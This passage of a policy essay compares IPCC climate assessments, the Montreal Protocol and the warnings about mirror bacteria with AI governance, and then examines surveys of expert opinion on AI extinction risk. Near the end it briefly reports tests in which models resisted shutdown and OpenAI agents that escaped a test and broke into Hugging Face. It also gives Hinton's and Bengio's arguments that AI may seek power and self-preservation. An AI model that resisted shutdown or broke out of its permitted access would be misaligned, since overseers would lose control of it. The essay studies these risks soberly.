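The link between the IPCC's assessments and climate policy is strongest at the beginning. The panel finished its first assessment, which governments had requested, in August 1990, and in December the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate convention. But governments did not accept everything that scientists thought necessary. The United States refused binding targets, so the convention asked rich countries only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels.

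Kyoto fits the sequence less neatly. In Berlin in spring 1995, governments decided to negotiate binding cuts, months before the panel completed its second assessment, so that report cannot explain the decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* credits earlier IPCC reports with influencing the Berlin meeting and describes the second assessment as a key input to the Kyoto talks. Ministers endorsed the second assessment in 1996 as the most authoritative available, which is good evidence that it helped keep the negotiations on course.

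Governments failed to agree on a climate treaty at Copenhagen in 2009, even though the IPCC had by then strengthened its main finding to "very likely" and shared a Nobel Peace Prize. They reached an agreement in Paris six years later. The science had become somewhat firmer, but the politics had changed more. The United States and China, the two largest emitters, had announced climate goals together in November 2014, and the price of solar panels had fallen by about 80%. Negotiators had also given up on binding national targets. Stronger evidence may have helped governments accept this looser agreement, but it had not persuaded them to accept the treaty they rejected at Copenhagen.

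The IPCC's 2018 report was partly a result of climate policy. The Paris conference had adopted 1.5 °C of warming as an aspirational limit, largely at the insistence of small island states, and asked the panel to study what meeting it would take. Within days of the report's publication in October 2018, the British government asked its statutory climate advisers whether its target of an 80% emissions cut by 2050 was still adequate. They recommended net zero in May 2019, and Parliament made it law that June.

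Of all these examples, the British case best passes the tests of timing and citation in official texts. Other possible causes include mass protests in London that spring and a departing prime minister who wanted a legacy. Sweden had also adopted a net-zero law in 2017, before the report existed. But the British advisers, whose job was to turn the report into a numerical target, could say exactly which new findings had changed their advice, and a 2008 law allowed ministers to revise the target when the science developed.

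Climate assessments have contributed to public statements by governments, new institutions and binding law. Enforced limits on emissions are rare. The Kyoto Protocol came closest of the climate treaties to enforcing them, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was set to miss its target.

### The summer of 1988

Hot, dry weather helped even this process, the usual example of policy led by science. On June 23, 1988, James Hansen, who directed a NASA climate institute, told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident that the world was warming beyond natural variation. The temperature in Washington was close to 100 °F, and a severe drought was ruining crops across the country. The New York Times put the testimony on its front page.

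Hansen had testified to the same committee in November 1987, when the press had paid little attention. He made a stronger claim the second time, so comparing the two hearings does not isolate the effect of the weather. Still, heat and drought gave journalists pictures and voters a reason to care. Hansen said that nobody could blame a particular heatwave on the greenhouse effect, although such events were becoming more likely. The public connected the two anyway. In August 1988 George H. W. Bush, campaigning for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect".

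The World Meteorological Organization's members had called for an international assessment the year before the heatwave, and officials were already arranging it, so the heatwave did not create the IPCC. But it probably turned climate change from a concern of specialist agencies into one that presidents and prime ministers had to address. This matches Birkland's finding that events speed up existing trends.

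Recurring floods, fires and heatwaves have given climate policy more such help since then. The climate record is therefore a poor test of what assessments achieve without any visible harm, and if anything it overstates what scientists could expect from the same effort on AI.

### The campaign to cultivate doubt

In 1989, the year after Hansen's testimony, oil, coal, car and chemical interests formed the Global Climate Coalition. The group lobbied against limits on emissions, sent representatives to IPCC meetings and emphasized uncertainty in public. But in a 1995 draft for members, its own advisers wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect "is well established and cannot be denied". They also rejected the main theories of climate skeptics as unconvincing, but the coalition left that passage out of the final version.

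The coalition attacked the IPCC's procedure as well as its conclusions. In 1996 it accused Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter on human influence, of improperly removing expressions of doubt after governments had met to accept the report. Santer had revised the chapter in response to review comments, as he had been asked to do at the meeting. The IPCC's slow, documented procedure helped to defend him, but the accusation had already appeared in leading newspapers. The panel's current rules permit only minor edits after acceptance, apart from changes needed to match the approved summary.

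Studies of the media suggest that such campaigns had an effect. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff sampled 636 articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that it is natural. The sociologist Justin Farrell analyzed more than 40,000 texts by 164 organizations skeptical of climate science or policy, and found that those with corporate funding were more likely to produce polarizing material. His analysis does not show how many readers the texts persuaded.

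The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula are more doubtful. They found that organized skeptics appeared in relatively little of the American news coverage they examined. Signals from party politicians, especially Democrats, were far more common, and Republican voters may have turned against climate policy partly in reaction to these signals. On that account, the campaign had more effect on what politicians in one party felt able to say than on what the public read.

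The most direct evidence that the coalition influenced a decision comes from the US government. President George W. Bush abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, and briefing notes for a State Department official about to meet the coalition stated that he had done so "in part, based on input from you". But the treaty was already in trouble over cost and fairness, which would have been formidable obstacles even if every senator had accepted the IPCC's findings. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy.

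### How AI differs from climate change

Any country can measure the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which the Global Carbon Project expects to average 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54% above the pre-industrial level. AI researchers have no comparable measure of how dangerous a model is. Existing laws use computing power as a substitute, but it measures only what went into a model. A treaty on AI would have to either limit some agreed quantity or regulate conduct.

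Climate assessments can also take years and remain useful, because the basic physics changes slowly. The seventh assessment began in July 2023 and will produce its first main report in 2028 at the earliest. In the analysis that the UN panel reproduced, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every 4.6 months. At that rate, it would double about thirteen times in five years, and an AI assessment that took that long would describe systems no longer in use.

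Agreement should be easier to reach on AI than on climate because fewer parties are involved. China, the United States and India together produced about 49% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025, according to figures in *Global Greenhouse Gas emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (Gratton, 2026). The rest came from nearly every other country, and from billions of people who drive, farm and heat their homes. Only a handful of companies, mostly in two countries, develop frontier AI models. However, each party could wreck an agreement by staying out.

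Independent scientists can get evidence about the climate more easily than evidence about AI. Oil companies kept some of their research private, but public agencies ran the weather stations and satellites, so scientists could study the atmosphere without the companies' help. AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, so reviewing published literature, as the IPCC does, works far less well for AI.

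The burdens of restricting fossil fuels and AI are harder to compare. Fossil fuels still power most of the world economy, and cutting them quickly means replacing power stations, vehicles and factories. Postponing the next frontier model would disrupt much less, because few people yet depend on it. But a country that gives up coal can replace it with solar power, whereas one that gives up the most capable AI has no substitute and may fear that a rival will gain a military advantage. Climate policy became easier as clean energy became cheap, and AI policy might too if researchers found ways to make powerful systems safe at little cost.

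### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI modeled on the IPCC in December 2018, nearly four years before ChatGPT's release. The US government objected that it might burden innovation, and the proposal became the more limited Global Partnership on AI, which began work in 2020 as a body for joint projects. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, revived the idea with several colleagues. Their panel would be run by scientists rather than diplomats, and would report regularly on AI's capabilities and risks without making policy recommendations. Ursula von der Leyen had called for a similar body the month before.

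Supporters' best argument for an official body like the IPCC is that governments negotiating over AI need a common account of the facts, and most cannot produce one alone. Such a body would also outlast any one summit or prime minister. The IPCC has lasted 38 years despite hostile governments, while the safety agenda of the AI summits lasted about two years.

Critics of an IPCC-style panel for AI have several objections, and the IPCC's own record supports most of them. Its assessments take too long, and governments that dislike the findings can stall the timetable or remove passages from the summary. Climate scientists also had decades of measurements when the panel began, whereas AI researchers still disagree about how to test for the most serious dangers, so requiring consensus could produce bland statements or a false appearance of agreement. Governments could also delay action by saying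 that they are waiting for the next report.

In 2024 researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University's Martin School suggested that the UN run a broad, inclusive assessment of AI while independent scientists produce a faster one on the risks of advanced AI. Governments now have roughly this arrangement in the UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report. Neither requires governments to approve the text line by line. This avoids the IPCC's worst delays but gives up the government endorsement that Dutch campaigners were able to use in court.

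For AI, giving up government approval of assessments in exchange for speed seems worthwhile, because a late assessment would be of little use even if every government had endorsed it. Governments could still gain some ownership of an assessment by asking the question it answers. The IPCC's 2018 report influenced policy partly because governments had asked a specific question, and because British ministers then had a law under which they could act on the answer. Before their next meeting in May 2027, governments could ask the UN panel on AI a similarly specific question, such as what evidence would justify restricting a model's release. They would find the answer harder to set aside than a general report that none of them had requested.

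## Ozone depletion and mirror bacteria: restraint before a disaster

The climate treaties have seldom forced a country to cut its emissions, but governments have almost ended production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They agreed on the first cuts in 1987, before anyone could identify a person harmed by ozone loss. In 2024 a group of biologists asked for restraint over "mirror bacteria", which nobody has yet made. Some of them stopped their own work toward creating such organisms.

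### From a calculation to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which makes them safe to handle. Molina and Rowland reasoned that the molecules would therefore survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. One chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because each reaction leaves it free to start another. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. When the paper was published, nobody had measured any loss of ozone from CFCs.

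American consumers began to avoid spray cans, and *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Rockström, González and Zaelke, 2025) counts such boycotts among the causes of the later success. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols. Some Nordic states took similar action, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). This was binding law based on a scientific warning alone, but it covered the easiest use to give up, since pump sprays and other propellants were already on sale and often cheaper.

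Other uses continued, and for some years the danger seemed to shrink. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16% of ozone would eventually be lost, but by 1984 its estimate was 2–4%. This was another case of the evidence dilemma, and DuPont, the largest producer, chose to wait. It opposed further rules, and said in a later position statement that any depletion would be gradual, that world production was not growing, and that research would probably settle the question before much harm occurred.

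In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. The United States and its allies wanted other countries to copy their aerosol bans, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity. But the delegates agreed to keep talking and to aim for a protocol in 1987 that would control CFCs.

Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly 40%. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". In 1986 the World Meteorological Organization, NASA and other agencies published an assessment in which about 150 scientists projected that CFC emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually thin the ozone layer by about 9% worldwide. Negotiations on controls began that December, and in September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It required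 industrial countries to cut their use of CFCs by about half by the end of the century.

### Did the ozone hole drive the treaty?

IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, like many popular accounts, says that the ozone hole frightened the world and leaders responded. In an essay for Think Global Health, two of the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria similarly cite CFCs as a case in which policymakers acted only after the harm was done.

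Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, disagreed. He told the US Senate that the treaty was a preventive measure against "speculative future dangers" rather than a response to harmful events (Benedick, 2005). He said the negotiators kept the hole out of their talks because scientists could not yet explain it, and relied on global projections instead. The dates partly support him. Governments had set their 1987 goal before the hole became public. The research flights that tied the hole to chlorine were still under way in September 1987, and scientists announced the first results two weeks after the treaty conference ended.

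But the hole could influence the treaty without being on the agenda. When DuPont came out in favor of worldwide production limits in 1986, its spokesman gave the Antarctic loss as one of the reasons, as Montague reported at the time in *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*. DuPont then made 20–25% of the world's CFCs, so its support removed a large obstacle. Maxwell and a co-author (1997), who studied the company's part in the treaty, list three influences: the political effect of the hole, DuPont's commercial interests, and the threat of regulation at home. An environmental group had sued the US government to make it decide on new CFC rules, and a settlement set a deadline in 1987. If the United States was going to regulate anyway, DuPont was better off with a treaty that also bound its foreign competitors.

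The hole therefore cannot explain why governments were negotiating, but it probably helped them agree on a cut as deep as 50%. Benedick recalled that during the talks few observers expected strong controls. Before the hole was reported, eleven years of warnings had produced aerosol bans in a few countries and a convention that set no limits. The hole had hurt nobody, so it was not a disaster, but it was sudden, visible and easy to picture. The years from 1974 to early 1985 show better than the treaty does what experts can achieve with no incident of any kind.

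### DuPont's three weeks

The ozone record also offers an unusually clear case of a scientific assessment changing what a company did. In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if their use proved a threat to health. In February 1988, five months after the Montreal conference, three US senators asked it to stop. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, refused on March 4. He repeated the promise but wrote that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a critical Greenpeace case study of the company.

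Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, announced that ozone had already declined by 1.7% to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere. DuPont then said it would end production as substitutes became available. This came only three weeks after its refusal, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. DuPont had already known about the Antarctic hole for almost three years. The new finding concerned the air above most of its customers and was based on measurements, whereas earlier projections had come from models.

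DuPont's 1975 promise probably helped, because the senators could hold the company to it. The promise resembles AI developers' safety frameworks, but it had no numerical threshold. DuPont judged for itself whether the evidence was good enough, and took thirteen years to decide that it was.

### Substitutes, few producers and scheduled reviews

DuPont could afford to change its position on CFCs. They brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell whatever replaced them. The market was worth $2.7 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, and DuPont was thought to be ahead in developing alternatives.

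But these substitutes were not all ready. In March 1988 company officials said that replacements for the main uses, chiefly refrigeration, were at least five years away. Chemists knew of promising compounds, but DuPont had cut back its research after 1980, when new American rules began to look unlikely. No customer would pay more for an alternative while CFCs remained cheap and legal. The treaty changed this by guaranteeing a future market. In 1987 it mattered most that companies could expect to find substitutes at a bearable price once they had a reason to look.

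A few chemical companies in rich countries produced most of the world's CFCs, which made the treaty easier to negotiate and to check. Governments could count output at the factory instead of inspecting every refrigerator. The treaty also restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave importers a reason to join.

The negotiators could act before the science was settled because they expected to revise the treaty. At least every four years, expert panels review the evidence and governments reconsider the limits. Governments can tighten controls on chemicals already in the treaty without every parliament ratifying the change. In September 1988, before the Protocol took effect, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency cited the Trends Panel and called for deeper cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). In 1990, governments agreed to end CFC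 production in industrial countries by 2000. DuPont then moved its own deadline up to 1996 after new findings from two UN agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). In 1992, governments also moved their deadline to 1996.

Production of ozone-depleting substances eventually fell by 98%, according to GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*. Of the cases compared here, this one went furthest toward enforced restraint, but it may be hard to repeat. DeSombre's *The experience of the Montreal Protocol* calls that experience "remarkably particular".

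### Bacteria that do not exist

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution cannot produce one because it works in small steps, and all the molecules would have to flip at once. Scientists might be able to build one in a laboratory. Chemists can already make some large mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA, and other researchers are trying to assemble an ordinary living cell from nonliving parts. If they succeed, somebody could repeat the procedure with mirror parts.

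*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a paper in Science with 38 authors, explains why mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Immune systems recognize and attack bacteria largely with molecules that fit together by shape, and many of these would not fit a mirror bacterium. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally helps the body prepare an immune response, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones. A mirror bacterium could not digest much of the food around it, but it could use some nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. Even if it grew slowly, it might still spread because little would kill it. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

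They also doubted that safeguards would hold. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but once it existed, someone else could remove that dependence. Drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. The paper concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence shows them to be safe. It asked funders to refuse such work and suggested preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. It did not ask for new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which may become useful drugs. A separate 299-page technical report set out the evidence.

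### How the builders became the critics

Chemists had published a brief warning about mirror organisms in 1992, but it had little effect. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favorite. One participant, John Glass, said that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room (Ornes 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). The foundation awarded about $4 million that year to a group that included Kate Adamala, who became the first author of the later warning. Funders in China and Europe supported related work.

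The foundation Open Philanthropy had meanwhile begun to study catastrophic biological risks. It paid for research by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who took his worries about mirror life to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman in 2022. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists to find a flaw in the argument, and none could. Through late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group tried to disprove the danger. Adamala joined and became convinced the danger was real, as did Glass, whose work on synthetic cells could have made mirror bacteria possible. Before publishing, the group briefed the White House, the UN and the British and Singaporean governments.

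Much of the persuasion therefore happened in private talks before the paper appeared, and these talks, more than the publication, explain why Adamala and Glass turned against the idea. The paper, which they wrote with colleagues, then gave funders and official bodies a text to act on.

### What the warning has achieved

By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Conferences followed in Paris and Manchester, and organizers scheduled another in Singapore for September 2026. The table lists the main responses from funders and official bodies, most of which appear in *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026).

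| Body | Response | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and some other US funders | Will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror organisms | Withholds their own money |
| UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse | A warning to applicants, with no ban |
| UNESCO's bioethics committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium | Advice to governments |
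| World Health Organization (WHO) | Published questions and answers on the risks | Information |
| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Urged governments to define "red lines" early | Advice to governments |

The official texts show where these ideas came from. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) quotes the Science paper's conclusion and describes the paper's technical report as the first in-depth assessment. No accident or election offers another explanation, and neither does public pressure, since the story soon faded from the news. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth told Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism* that she had expected an outcry and was shocked when none came. A warning may not need public attention if the people who could cause the harm are few and already listening.

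None of these responses is a law, so the formal result is modest. In practice the warning may have achieved more. Two of the *Science* authors wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) also found no group known to be pursuing it. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) notes that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. These accounts may not conflict, since a laboratory could hold that goal without working on it now, but nobody is inspecting laboratories to find out.

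The agreement is also weaker on the steps that come before a whole organism. According to Zadeh, the biologist Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has tried for ten years to build a mirror ribosome, the machine that would let a cell make mirror proteins. Zhu says it could speed up drug discovery and that a living mirror organism is far beyond present science. Adamala wants scientists to stop short of building mirror ribosomes because she thinks the path from there to a living organism would be fairly simple. This disagreement will test the scientists' restraint more than a promise not to build a mirror organism, which most of them could not build anyway.

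Some scientists think the alarm about mirror bacteria is unwarranted. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, argues that a mirror organism would struggle to find food and compete because the molecules around it would have the opposite handedness. Others point out that some sugars on the surface of cells already occur in both mirror-image forms, and that immune systems recognize both. Researchers can test some of these claims by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without making anything that reproduces. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, has listed suitable experiments.

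Experts put mirror life 10 to 30 years away, and policymakers are still learning the basics. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) was written in November for officials who might be new to the idea. The restraint has lasted about two years so far, but it has not yet been tested by a company with a product to sell, and abandoning the project meant giving up only small grants and an exciting ambition.

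### Which of these conditions AI meets

Frontier AI most resembles CFCs in having few producers, so governments would need to bind only a few companies at first. Employees of AI companies often claim that no company can slow down alone. DuPont accepted limits on CFCs when a treaty promised to bind its competitors too, so a company that refuses to act alone may still support a rule for everyone.

Safe substitutes are much harder to find for AI than for CFCs or mirror bacteria. Refrigerators work with other coolants, and chemists can make mirror drugs without mirror bacteria, so people could avoid the danger and keep most of the benefit. With AI, the benefit and the danger often come from the same ability. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. Developers might be able to remove some narrow knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen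 more dangerous, with little effect on most users. That would be a partial restriction, closer to the ban on CFCs in aerosols than to the full phase-out of CFCs.

AI experts have only part of the control that biologists had over mirror life. The biologists who warned about mirror life included people whose skills the project needed, and public agencies and foundations paid for the work. When they withdrew, little of the project remained. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio cannot stop a training run by declining to take part. The company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk could have stopped their own companies' training runs, but they had investors, customers and rivals, and they continued. Private money also makes it harder for a research funder to enforce restraint by refusing a grant.

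The timing also differs, because biologists could study the danger of mirror bacteria before building any, by experimenting on harmless parts. AI developers usually learn what a new model can do by training it, and by then they have paid for it and want to sell it.

Scheduled reviews would be the easiest feature of the ozone treaty to copy. Governments could begin with a modest limit on AI and commit to reviewing it every year as new evidence came in, which would let them act before they agreed on how large the danger was. But an AI treaty would also have to give its reviewers access to companies' models and test results, a kind of access that ozone scientists never needed from DuPont.

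## Disagreement among experts and how the public reads it

Most specialists who have spoken publicly about mirror bacteria agree that nobody should make them, but AI researchers disagree openly about whether their own technology could destroy humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the chance, which run from effectively zero to near certainty. A minister who asks what the experts think can therefore get very different answers, depending on who replies and how the minister words the question.

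### Signatures, surveys and forecasts

A petition records only the people who agree with it. Nobody knows, for example, how many people saw the 2023 statement on extinction risk and declined to sign. Signatures show that some prominent people hold a view, but they are weak evidence of how common it is.

In a survey, everyone in a defined group, such as all researchers who published at certain conferences, gets the same questions. The results include skeptical and indifferent researchers if they reply.

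Structured forecasting uses a smaller, chosen panel whose members give probabilities for precisely defined events, explain their reasoning and often revise their numbers after reading other people's. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters spent four months on questions about threats to humanity. Eighty of them were "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Organizers can check forecasts about the next few years but not those about 2100, and people who are good at predicting elections may not be good at predicting human extinction.

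### The survey of 2,778 researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2022, offering them $50 for about 16 minutes' work. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid appealing mainly to people worried about it. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

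One question asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). Thirty-eight percent gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, and the median answer was 5%. But 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. A journalist could truthfully use these results to report that AI researchers are hopeful or that many of them fear extinction.

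Respondents' answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The median estimate was 5% among those asked for the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, but 10% among those asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to occur, so it cannot be more likely. Respondents also gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance of doing so at every *occupation* only by 2116.

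The respondents agreed more about research than about probabilities. Seventy percent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. They split almost evenly on the pace of AI progress, with 35% wanting it slower and 38% wanting it faster.

### What a 15% response rate allows

The 38% figure describes people who replied. To estimate the share among everyone invited, let *q* be the unknown share of non-respondents who would also have given the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. Then:

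share of all invited = (0.15 × 0.38) + (0.85 × *q*) = 0.057 + 0.85*q*

The share would be 5.7% if no non-respondent held this view (*q* = 0) and 90.7% if all of them did (*q* = 1). Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the non-respondents' views.

| Assumption about non-respondents | *q* | Share of all invited |
|---|---|---|
| None held this view | 0% | 6% |
| Half as likely as respondents to hold it | 19% | 22% |
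| As likely as respondents | 38% | 38% |
| One and a half times as likely | 57% | 54% |
| All held it | 100% | 91% |

Many skeptics suspect that worried people are more likely to answer such surveys. If non-respondents were no more worried than respondents, the range would shrink to between 6% and 38%. But surveys may instead overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

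Grace and colleagues compared 369 people who replied to their survey with 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Respondents from industry and universities had the same median on the extinction questions, so correcting for that imbalance would change little. The figure therefore stays close to 38% if non-respondents think like respondents with similar careers. However, public records of jobs and citations do not show how worried someone is.

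If fewer than 10% of all the researchers invited took extinction seriously, then at most about 5% of non-respondents did, roughly an eighth of the rate among respondents. Such a large gap seems unlikely for a paid survey with a vague invitation. Even if no non-respondents held this view, about 1,000 published AI researchers did. The survey is good evidence that a substantial minority take extinction seriously, but poor evidence for any exact percentage.

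A self-selected audience can differ far more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a discussion at Harvard answered a version of one of the extinction questions before the event, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%.

### Newer estimates

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds, saw one another's reasons and could revise their ratings. The panel gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments added no new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Five risks stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards.

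These numbers describe much smaller disasters than the 2023 survey's, though they look more alarming. Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion would count as a catastrophe. The figures are also averages, so a few very high answers can pull them up. Experts chosen for their knowledge of AI risk may also be unusually worried about it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a standing panel. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its 339 experts as people policymakers would be likely to consult, including leading computer scientists, economists and staff at AI companies. In the second round of questions, 277 experts took part (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025), about 82% of a panel of 339. That figure isn't comparable with the 15% who answered a one-off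 email, because the panel members had already agreed to join.

The panel's most relevant results come from a round that closed on June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarizes them but doesn't give the number of respondents. It defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid enough that AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

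The difference matters because experts have underestimated the speed of progress in at least one field. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In 2025, the median member of the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the panel put the chance below 30%. OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems in September 2026, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. Anyone who now thinks rapid progress is more likely has reason to give the 10% figure more weight, although this does not show that the estimates of catastrophe are too low.

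Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, so a government cannot settle their disagreements by asking a different profession. About half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between individuals, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty.

### The main positions

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are the best-known scientists worried about AI. In 2023 Bengio gave a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Hinton's estimate as 10–20% and that of their fellow Turing Award winner Yann LeCun as below 0.01%. The three figures may not refer to the same event, since some people mean extinction and others mean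 a permanent loss of human power.

Hinton argues that digital systems have an advantage over brains because thousands of copies of a model can learn from different data and combine what they learn, while people pass on knowledge slowly through speech and writing. Hinton therefore expects AI to become more intelligent than people, and can think of few cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. A system with almost any goal would also have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it achieve that goal. Bengio worries most about AI agents that act on their own, because training that rewards success may give them aims nobody chose, including self-preservation, and companies are competing to make them more independent. Bengio has proposed building systems that explain and predict but have no goals of their own.

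LeCun replies that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He says humans have that desire because they evolved as a social species, and engineers need not build it into machines. He expects engineers to give AI fixed objectives and guardrails and to make it safe by gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines. He also argues that alarm about language models is premature because they understand the physical world poorly and cannot really reason or plan. The mathematical results of 2026 count against his claim about reasoning, at least for problems where a computer can check the answer, but they do not settle whether capable machines will seek power. The laboratory tests in which models resisted shutdown are some evidence that unwanted aims can appear without anyone building them in, though researchers had arranged the situations.

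Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a different view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but expect this to take decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and power companies to adopt AI slowly too, because mistakes there can have serious consequences and regulators oversee them. They argue that however well a model does on tests, people decide how much power it has, and can limit its permissions, monitor it and require human approval for important steps. They would rather strengthen society's defenses than restrict who may build AI, because they think such restrictions would concentrate power in a few hands.

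They have also argued that probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. Narayanan nevertheless co-wrote the paper by Murphy and colleagues. This is consistent with his argument, since many of the panel's questions concern near-term events that people can later check.

Slow adoption gives less protection against what AI systems do inside the company developing them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was an ordinary security failure that standard measures can fix. A government would still have to decide whether it trusts companies to fix it in time.

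Some of the disagreement may reflect what researchers have read. In a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that those least familiar with basic AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The survey does not show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people seek the arguments out.

### Eight weeks of argument

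If experts disagree mainly because they haven't heard each other's reasons, discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. These were the same skeptics who said that the discovery of a self-copying AI would raise their estimate tenfold. Nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, found through Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and debating, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

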